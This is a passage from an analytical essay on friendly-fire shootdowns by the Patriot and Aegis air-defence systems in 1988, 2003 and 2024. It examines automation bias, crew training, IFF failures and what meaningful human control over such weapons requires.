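The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The software's criteria for that label covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

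The Patriot crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used the simple, unencrypted IFF Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, a failure that the cockpit did not always display. Ground staff had checked it before take-off, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any query during the mission.

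Better communications might still have saved the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a pair of British jets returning to base.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove gives three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, but that may cover more than the time they had to choose. If they had waited, the classification would probably have changed as the jet's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision, according to a book by Paul Scharre that Bode and Watts cite.

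CENTCOM blamed the aircraft's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors, along with the rules of engagement, the training and the aircraft's route, which planners had drawn without considering where the batteries were. The British account is more useful because transponders fail in every war, and such failures will lead to more deaths if the procedures stay the same.

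It is less clear which mode the battery was in. The British account describes a crew that decided to fire and launched the missile, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the automatic mode. If the British account is right, a person approved the shot after making the required check, which a malfunctioning friendly aircraft could not pass.

### The F-16, a day later

In the next friendly-fire incident, a US Air Force F-16 attacked a Patriot radar about 30 miles (48 km) south of Najaf. The radar had locked on to the F-16, and the pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar dish. No one was hurt. This happened a day after the Tornado loss, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003), though Bode and Watts date it to 25 March.

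The pilot believed the battery was an enemy one. IFF doesn't cover ground radars, so the pilot had to judge from the radar signal and whatever was known about friendly positions. It isn't public how many seconds the pilot had or whether anyone on the radio could have helped. If the battery was preparing to fire, as the *Post* reported, shooting first may have saved the pilot's life.

The Tornado shootdown may have made this mistake more likely. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. A pilot who believes that will be quick to shoot at a radar, which gives Patriot crews who hear of the attack more reason to fear the next anti-radiation missile symbol they see.

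### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that they told the batteries to put their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. The system could then classify and select targets but not fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready".

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, was near Karbala in central Iraq in one of two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises CENTCOM's findings. One Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which designated it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report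 made the other units "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, and White died.

Hawley describes the end differently. The officer in the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," and meant only that the battery should prepare. The officer either didn't know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode, where a ready launcher fires at once. If so, nobody decided to shoot, and the extra safeguard caused an order to prepare to launch a missile.

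*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports that version. Riggs was a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, and his sources also said that an order to bring up the launchers set off an automated launch. Pressing a tab would have shown the crew whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

The accounts also differ on what was on the screen. CENTCOM said the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference produced a track where there was nothing, and that the Patriot missile flew to that spot, turned on its seeker to find a ballistic missile, and found White's F/A-18 instead. If so, the state of White's IFF, which the public accounts don't give, may have been irrelevant, because the track didn't come from his aircraft. The shootdown would also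 be an extreme version of the problem with any acquisition basket, since no one had selected a real object as the target.

The evidence will probably never settle this. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs.

The other F/A-18 survived. About 100 miles (160 km) farther south, its symbol changed from unknown to ballistic missile on the screens of another battery, Alpha. Alpha's crew also received an order to launch, but its officers waited, looked at the flight data and held their fire. They had the same equipment as their colleagues and saw the same kind of false label, but they were farther back and had more time.

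An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the command centre for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since everyone had done what the Army trained them to do. CENTCOM announced that it would discipline no one.

### Some 41,000 flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

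The board found three weaknesses behind the attacks on friendly forces. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems rarely shared what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews were operating with many friendly aircraft overhead.

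Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war. The board gave the ratio of sorties to the nine missile engagements as 4,000 to 1. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries had potentially millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at some point.

Patriot's friendly-fire record looks very poor or very good depending on the denominator. Two of the eleven targets that Patriot crews engaged were friendly, or 18 percent, but two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. A crew looking at a missile symbol needs a different number, the share of such symbols that turn out to be real missiles.

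Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, 96 percent of missile symbols were wrong. How much a second battery's confirmation helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's, as with Pakistan's linked radars. The table's figures are based on 200 false tracks and two batteries that always detect a real missile.

| How often a second battery repeats a false track | False tracks that both batteries report | Chance that a track both report is a real missile |
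|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 time in 10 | 20 | 31% |
| 1 time in 2 | 100 | 8% |
| Always | 200 | 4% |

Batteries that run the same software and stand close enough to suffer the same interference probably belong near the bottom of the table. The soldiers who were reassured by each other's reports on 2 April were in effect assuming that the top row applied. Riggs's sources said White's symbol looked much more convincing than the usual false tracks, so the crew's odds were better than those in the table, but nobody knows by how much.

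The board recommended a working IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, better data sharing, and a procedure that gave operators more oversight and control.

### How the Army taught crews to trust the machine

The Patriot cases suggest that automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can result from training rather than laziness. The Army had told its crews that the system was reliable, drilled them in acting quickly on what it displayed, and given them little practice at questioning it.

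The job itself makes checking hard. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, wrote to Hawley's laboratory in 2004 to ask how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are bad at this, because they stop paying close attention to a machine that is nearly always right. They also lose the habit of working out for themselves what is in the air, so when something odd appears they have one minute to rebuild the whole picture. More automation therefore calls for better-trained crews, the opposite of what the Army had concluded after 1991.

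Operators can also lose trust in a system overnight. According to Riggs, on the day after White's death, the battery that had fired on the F/A-18 had lost contact with the command centre when its radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had authority to shoot but held their fire because they no longer trusted the radar. Riggs's sources thought the tracks were friendly aircraft, so the officers were probably right. But intelligence officers had predicted a chemical missile attack in that area, and if even one track had been such a missile, holding fire could have led to many deaths.

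Hawley wants crews to learn from hard cases in training which kinds of tracks the software gets wrong, so that their trust depends on the situation. This seems a better aim than telling them to be more sceptical. Soldiers in Kuwait had tried to learn this before the invasion. Riggs saw a Raytheon employee burst into an operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" as soldiers were about to fire on a Navy F/A-18, and the company's trainer couldn't reproduce the false tracks for practice. An internal Army report later acknowledged that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen such tracks before the war and that nobody had told the units in Kuwait.

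### Patriot crews since 2003

After White's death the Air Force required Patriot units to get an Air Force controller's approval for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because approval could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot protected.

The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. By then the Army had added oversight to the chain of command and taught trainees to question the system's labels. But it had not lengthened training much, and soldiers still moved on from the control station before they became experts. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

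Much less is publicly known about 2025 and 2026. *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that the Army calls Patriot its "most stressed force element" and plans to add four battalions. An overstretched force has less time for the training that Hawley thinks essential. The Gulf in 2026 also combined drones, ballistic missiles and many friendly jets, much as the Defense Science Board had expected of future wars. Public accounts of the Iran war don't establish which mode American crews used or how often they had to ask permission to fire. Crews probably didn't wait for individual approval against ballistic missiles, but this is a guess.

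### Has automation made human control meaningless?

Bode and Watts argue that the problem goes far beyond Patriot. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, studied several shootdowns in detail, and concluded that automation has made human control meaningless in some engagements. Operators have too little time to deliberate and too little insight into complex software. Several short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target, and each upgrade automates a little more of the work. The operator's remaining role is small but "impossibly complex", because it requires catching the rare mistakes of a system that is faster than any person.

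Their larger worry is about precedent. By using such systems for decades, states have come to accept a thin kind of supervision as normal, while diplomats debate what control over future weapons ought to mean. Bode and Watts would write three conditions for real control into international law:

- The operator understands how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
- The operator understands the surrounding situation well enough to judge a target.
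- The operator is able to scrutinise the system's choice instead of simply trusting it.

They add that the operator must also be able to abort an attack.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of the three conditions, through no fault of their own. No one had told them how broad the software's criteria were, they couldn't see the wider air picture, and their training discouraged doubt. The conditions also explain why Alpha Battery got it right, since its officers had the time and the inclination to look at the data. The conditions therefore seem a better test of human control than whether someone pressed a button.

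The evidence that automation is to blame is weaker. Besides Patriot and the Iranian airliner that a US cruiser shot down in 1988, Bode and Watts examine two cases:

- **Malaysia Airlines Flight 17.** On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile, fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine, killed all 298 people on board. The launcher seems to have been operating without the rest of its battery, so its crew probably lacked the data to recognise an airliner.
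- **Ukraine International Flight 752.** On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor crew near Tehran, on high alert for American cruise missiles, shot down an airliner and killed 176 people. Iran said the operator couldn't reach superiors and had about ten seconds to decide.

Bode and Watts acknowledge that they don't know how much of the Buk's operation was automatic, and they think the Tor was probably in manual mode. Both crews lacked information, and the Tor crew also lacked time. A fully manual system with the same radar and broken radio link could have killed the same people. The 1988 exercise is consistent with this, because restoring IFF cut mistaken shots from 50 to 6 percent without changing who fired.

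Studying disasters also hides the times when supervision worked. If Riggs is right about hundreds of false missile tracks, crews or their commanders declined to shoot at nearly all of them, which was a meaningful check even if it failed twice.

Davidovic (2022), a philosopher at the University of Iowa, accepts in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that human control is often an illusion, but argues that whether a weapon works better with a person in the loop is a factual question. At superhuman speeds, as in a ship's self-defence, the answer will sometimes be no, and insisting on a person would then lead to deaths for the sake of appearances. Davidovic also describes how human control can become meaningless during development. If testers keep rejecting correct recommendations, designers change the display until people agree with the machine. The finished system scores well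 partly because its designers have removed the reasons to disagree.

The 2003 war only partly supports the argument about speed. The software would probably have done better against real ballistic missiles than people approving each step. But a Patriot with no crew would have handled false missile tracks far worse than the actual crews did, since it might have fired at all fifteen tracks on the day after White's death. The best division of work between crew and software therefore depended on whether a missile was real, and real and false missiles looked identical on the screen. Davidovic's argument is much stronger for a ship's gun with six seconds to stop an incoming missile, because a supervisor can contribute little after switching it on.

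The other reply is that air defence is a poor guide to the AI weapons now in development. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, said systems such as Israel's Iron Dome seemed acceptable because they work within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people and allow an override. ARI, a US advocacy group for AI regulation, argued in April 2026 that Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why they failed. Machine-learning software has no such rules and can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data. Armed forces also want to use it on the ground and in cities, where far more can confuse it than in the sky.

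ARI is right about the software, and a good record in air defence would be little evidence of how a drone that hunts soldiers in a town would behave. But the old systems were less bounded and harder to understand than ARI implies. There were thousands of friendly flights over Iraq for every missile. Raytheon's own trainer couldn't reproduce the false tracks, and CENTCOM's published summary didn't explain how experienced soldiers mistook a jet for a missile. Patriot's criteria also failed partly because its designers had written them for missiles worldwide instead of Iraq's, which resembles the mismatch between training and use that ARI fears in newer systems. The human problem is almost the same with newer systems, because a person who supervises learned software has the same minute of panic and even less chance of knowing why a label appeared.

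ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for time-critical defences, which US policy already treats more leniently. Patriot would presumably qualify for the exception when it defends against ballistic missiles. The rule wouldn't have saved the Tornado, since the Patriot crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide.

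## Two Aegis cruisers: the airliner of 1988 and the Navy jet of 2024

A warship's crew has the same problem as a Patriot crew, often with less warning, because a missile flying just above the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. The US Navy uses Aegis, which combines radar, software and missiles. It first went to sea in 1983 and now equips American cruisers and destroyers. Two Aegis cruisers have shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. On 3 July 1988, USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another.

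In both cases, the ship's captain decided to fire. The *Vincennes* had accurate data about the airliner, but crew members reported something different. On the *Gettysburg*, equipment that should have recognised the jets as friendly kept failing, but the people on watch believed it was working.

### How Aegis divides the work

*Overview of the Fire Control Loop Process for Aegis LEAP Intercept* (Landis, 2001) describes three steps: detect, control and engage. The ship's SPY-1 radar searches the sky and turns what it finds into tracks. Software then evaluates the tracks and displays them to the crew. Once someone orders an engagement, another program works out where an interceptor could meet the target and prepares a Standard Missile, the Navy's main type of surface-to-air missile.

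Both cruisers fired the SM-2, a missile that the ship steers by radio for much of its flight. Most versions then home on the reflection of a radar beam from the ship. The crew therefore stays connected to the missile for longer than a pilot who launches one and leaves. Landis's diagram of an engagement also includes an order for the missile to destroy itself.

The crew works in the combat information centre, a windowless room full of consoles. Large screens give the captain an overview, and an operator who selects a track can read its details on a small display. Ships and aircraft exchange tracks by data link, using Link 11 in 1988 and mainly Link 16 now. A newer network, Cooperative Engagement Capability, lets ships pool their radar measurements. Each track has a number so that everyone can refer to the same aircraft, but the number can change when two ships turn out to be tracking the same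 object.

A captain can preset rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, that determine how much of an engagement the software handles. Under the most cautious settings, a person starts each engagement and approves each shot. At intermediate settings, the software applies a rule and a person takes the last step. Landis describes a planned test off Hawaii in which the software would calculate a ballistic missile's landing point. If that point lay inside a preset area, the software would issue the engagement order itself, work out when to fire, and prompt an operator to launch.

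Aegis can select and attack targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). The US term for this is a supervised autonomous weapon, which also covers Patriot in automatic mode. The Navy publishes little about the exact settings, and its released copy of the 1988 inquiry is blank under the heading that covers them.

That inquiry does record that the crew of the *Vincennes* had set the ship's radar-guided gun, a last-moment defense against missiles, to automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. Presumably the gun could pick out a target but not shoot until someone lifted the hold. Commanders tried a similar arrangement with Patriot in 2003, and it failed when an officer asked for the launchers to be made ready.

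The US military began automating air defence after Japanese kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. The main reason for automating it is still that there is little time to respond.

### A hundred seconds, or thirty-three

A ship's radar can't see past the horizon. If the antenna is 16 metres above the water and a missile flies 10 metres above it, the missile comes into view about 30 km away. At 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, it arrives in 100 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in 33.

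The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose that:

- The crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship.
- The interceptor averages 500 metres a second, including the time it takes to leave the launcher and turn.
- The radar needs 10 seconds to form a reliable track.
- It takes 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
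| Reaches the ship after | 100 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Is 5 km away after | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Latest moment to launch | 73 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Time left for people to decide | 63 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time left if they want a second try | 39 seconds | None: a second try is impossible |

In that time, an operator has to notice the track, and someone has to send an IFF query and find out whether a friendly or civil aircraft should be there. An officer then makes a recommendation, and the captain accepts or rejects it. A practised crew can do this in a minute, but in eight seconds a captain can only accept or reject a label on a screen without checking whether it is right.

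To have any say in how the ship responds to the faster missile, the captain has to do most of the thinking before it appears. An automatic rule is easier to defend here than in most of air combat because it can be narrow. Hardly anything except an anti-ship missile comes over the horizon toward the ship at wave height and 900 metres a second.

Neither the airliner nor the F/A-18 behaved like that. Radar can detect an aircraft at altitude from much farther away, and the *Vincennes* picked up Flight 655 at 87 km. The missiles hit it a little over seven minutes later.

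### Flight 655, 3 July 1988

Iran and Iraq had been at war for almost eight years, and American warships were protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Pentagon then made clear to its captains that they didn't have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Shortly before the shootdown, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American intelligence warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

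The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his team could compare the cruiser's Aegis data tapes with what the crew remembered. However, the Navy was investigating itself, and the released report doesn't mention that the *Vincennes* was inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, acknowledged the ship's location in 1992.

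The *Vincennes* had never been in combat before that morning. At 10:13 local time it opened fire on Iranian gunboats, one of which had shot at its helicopter. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The ship was still fighting the boats when the airliner approached.

| Local time | Distance from the cruiser | Altitude in the ship's data | What the crew thought or reported |
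|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 87 km | Just after take-off | Unknown, assumed to be an enemy |
| 10:20 | 63 km | 6,160 feet | An F-14 |
| 10:21 | 54 km | 7,000 feet | An F-14, though one officer suggested an airliner |
| 10:22 | 37 km | 10,000 feet | An F-14; the captain decided not to fire yet |
| 10:23 | 28 km | 11,000 feet | An F-14, and soon afterwards a descending one |
| 10:24 | 19 km | 12,950 feet | An F-14 diving at the ship; the missiles launched |

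The F-14 label came from a misread IFF signal. The airliner's transponder sent a civil code, Mode III, throughout the flight. The identification supervisor was using a separate IFF display that covered only a chosen patch of sky and didn't follow the track. He had set it over Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered the query with a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal out to sea. The code appeared briefly, and he announced an F-14. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner's track.

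Recent experience made the mistake easier to believe. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. The supervisor checked the airline timetable, but it showed Flight 655 leaving at 9:50.

### A climbing aircraft that people saw descend

About 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on details of air tracks, began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. He repeated this whenever there was a gap on the internal radio circuit, and by the end he was shouting. The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, and the coordinator's own display would have shown the same.

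The displays of the sailors broadcasting warnings to the aircraft would also have shown that it was climbing. The sailors read out its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, all of which matched the tapes.

Navy doctors who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have misread his display, or called out decreasing distances that others mistook for altitudes. These explanations are plausible, but none accounts for everything the crew remembered.

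A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The ship first reported the airliner on the data link as track 4474, but the number later changed to 4131. Two minutes before the launch, the old number belonged to a different aircraft about 200 km away, flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up its details for five seconds. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, when it was about 380. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had shared the airliner's number during the engagement. Someone could still have looked up the old number, but the idea that anyone relied on it is only a guess.

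The captain, Will Rogers, had little chance to notice the error. The large screens in front of him couldn't display altitude as it changed, and his own screen was showing the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and equipment onto the floor. He relied on his air-warfare officer, who had the right figures on the console in front of him and didn't check them.

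Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer supervising the operators. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, concluded that this change had removed a second check on what the operators reported.

### The people who could have stopped it

At least five people outside the captain's immediate circle had some reason or chance to intervene. An officer on the *Vincennes* stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. On USS *Sides*, a frigate about 33 km away, two sailors concluded from the civil code that the aircraft was an airliner taking pilgrims to Mecca. They remembered telling their tactical officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* judged that it wasn't a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

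The fifth was the admiral commanding the task force in Bahrain. Rogers told him he intended to fire on an Iranian F-14 at 20 nautical miles (37 km) unless it turned away. The admiral agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The admiral had no usable data link to the cruiser, so he couldn't check what he was agreeing to.

The warnings didn't help. The military broadcasts were addressed to an Iranian fighter. Those on the civil emergency frequency were addressed to an unidentified aircraft by its course, speed and altitude, so a pilot had to work out that the message was meant for him. Fogarty thought the crew of Flight 655 was probably too busy after take-off to be listening. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. In June a British Airways flight had turned as an American warship directed and immediately nearly hit another airliner.

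At 37 km, Rogers held fire because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he would expect from an attacking fighter. About a minute and a half later, he turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner some 20 seconds after the first launch. Nobody on the cruiser had a reason to abort them, because everyone responsible for the decision to fire believed the target was an F-14.

### Which mistake mattered?

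Crowe thought the errors had made little difference. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way because it had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and ignored every warning. Crowe also doubted that the reported descent had been decisive.

Crist disagreed about the descent, which he thought "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information in Aegis. Crist and Fogarty's view seems more convincing. Rogers had already held his fire once because a piece of evidence was missing, so he was weighing what he heard. Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

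But Crowe was right that the label "assumed hostile" had a large effect on how the crew treated the airliner. Following a standing procedure, they applied it when the airliner crossed the coast, and from then on they needed proof that the aircraft was harmless. A civil code couldn't prove that, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used one, and neither could flying in an airline corridor, since corridors covered at least half of the Gulf.

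The first official account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its corridor. The cruiser's report put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, an altitude it passed through 33 seconds after the missiles had hit it.

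Fogarty found no negligence, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci cancelled the only letter of censure Crist had issued, which was to the air-warfare officer, so no one was disciplined. The Pentagon promised to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty also recommended an IFF display that follows the selected track and exercises in which some incoming drones fly like airliners.

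### The *Gettysburg*, 22 December 2024

Some reports put the shootdown at 11:25 p.m. on 21 December and others at about 2 a.m. on the 22nd. The first time is in UTC, which the investigators used. Local time in the Red Sea off Yemen is three hours ahead, so the shootdown happened at 2:25 a.m. on 22 December. The other reports rounded this to about 2 a.m. The times below are local.

The *Gettysburg* was the air-defence commander for the USS *Harry S. Truman* aircraft carrier group. It had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), a public-radio reporting project. The group had been in the Red Sea for a week, and that night it launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

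By about 2:20 a.m. most of the group's aircraft had landed, and watchstanders on the *Gettysburg* believed that all of them had, according to Marine Corps Times. In fact some jets on defensive patrol and some refuelling aircraft were still flying. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the redacted report, gives this sequence:

- **2:23.** The *Gettysburg* detected two incoming tracks. They were F/A-18s on their way to land, but the ship had them as unknown, and the crew took them for cruise missiles.
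- **2:24.** The ship announced by radio that it was engaging the first track, and fired an SM-2 in what the crew believed was self-defence.
- **About 40 seconds later.** It fired a second SM-2 at the other jet.

The crew of the first jet saw the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a Houthi weapon. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and rescuers later picked them up. The second crew, who had seen the first jet explode, switched on their afterburners and considered ejecting. The missile fired at them passed about 30 metres away after its motor had burned out. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire, and public accounts don't explain why.

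The jets' behaviour should have raised doubts. The first was flying at about 2,000 feet and 300 knots (154 metres a second), which is about half the speed of the slower missile in the earlier example but too fast for a propeller-driven drone. It isn't public whether anyone on the cruiser looked at the speed before the launch.

### Equipment that the crew thought was working

The *Gettysburg*'s IFF had failed an average of eleven times a day in the week before the shootdown, according to Shukla. It failed and had to be reset five times in the last five hours, and nobody reported this to the carrier group. Link 16, which should have shown the ship where friendly aircraft were, had been down from about 9 p.m. until just after midnight.

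TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser's own helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the SPY-1 radar's coverage until shortly before the engagement. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre was changing over at the time.

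The watchstanders on duty didn't know that the IFF was faulty. The crew seems to have taken the lack of an IFF reply as information about the jets, when the problem was in their own equipment.

They also knew too little about the plan. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven with the carrier group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint ten-day training voyage to two days. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strikes and had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. According to Shukla, the slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the distances at which the ship and the fighters should hand targets to each other.

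### Who could have called a halt?

The group used "command by negation," in which a subordinate commander announces an action and carries it out unless a superior says no. Rogers had run the *Vincennes*'s control room in much the same way. The arrangement is fast, but it needs a superior who is listening and knows enough to object.

On the carrier, a military lawyer noticed that something the *Gettysburg* had called a missile was marked with the symbol for friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the officer running the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Other calls to cease fire went out, but people on the cruiser ignored them or didn't hear them, TWZ reports.

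Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. That is a demanding standard, because in the 40 seconds between the shots someone on the carrier had to realise that the first target was friendly, convince the admiral and reach the cruiser on a busy circuit. The officers on the *Gettysburg* were better placed to hold the second missile, but they had no reason to doubt the first.

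The investigators were harder on the captain than Fogarty had been on Rogers. They found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him, though they added that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. It has not disclosed the names of others it held accountable or any punishments they received.

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little training together, sailors who didn't challenge each other's mistakes, and poor cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16, and The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failure contributed. This account is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings or the Navy's later actions. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem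 involved Aegis software across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown.

### Would more time, better displays or more automation have helped?

More time would probably have saved the F/A-18, because the jets would have been landing on the carrier within minutes. Investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

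Whether it would have saved the airliner is less clear. Flight 655 was 19 km away when Rogers fired and was covering about 12 km a minute. After another minute it would have been about 7 km from the ship, where his missiles might no longer have been able to stop an attacker. But a few seconds would have been enough if someone had used them to read the altitude twice.

A better display would therefore have helped most on the *Vincennes*. An arrow on the large screen showing that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted the shouted reports that it was descending at the moment of decision. Crowe recommended something like it. The *Gettysburg*'s crew needed to see that their IFF had stopped working. A screen can show the same blank whether a jet didn't answer or the query never went out properly, and during an attack, a crew that can't tell which happened will tend to believe the more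 dangerous explanation.

In the terms Bode and Watts proposed for meaningful control, the *Vincennes* crew had good information but failed to scrutinise their conclusion. The *Gettysburg* crew didn't understand the state of their own system or what was in the air around them, so careful scrutiny of the screen might only have made them more confident.

The effect of more automation depends on the firing rule. If Aegis had fired only at aircraft that were descending towards the ship and had no civil code, Flight 655 would have reached Dubai. If it had fired at any "assumed hostile" aircraft that came within 37 km and ignored warnings, it would have shot the airliner down about a minute and a half before Rogers did. On the *Gettysburg*, an automated system that relied on IFF would have used the same faulty data as the crew, and might also have fired at the third jet, which the crew spared.

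Automation could be more useful as a check on the crew. Software on the *Vincennes* could have compared the reported descent with the radar data and warned of the mismatch. On the *Gettysburg*, it could have counted the IFF failures and required a second source before labelling an aircraft as a threat. Shukla similarly argues that command by negation suits a group whose systems all work, and that known faults should have led commanders to tighten control.

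But a second source takes time, and a ship facing the 900-metre-a-second missile has only eight seconds. If the ship's IFF is unreliable, the captain can't solve the problem after the missile appears. The group can agree in advance on routes and heights for returning aircraft, so that the ship can tell which tracks are probably friendly without an IFF reply. That works only if the crew knows the plan. On 22 December the *Gettysburg*'s crew had about two slides, and the relevant part was missing.

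## The rules on human control: US Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

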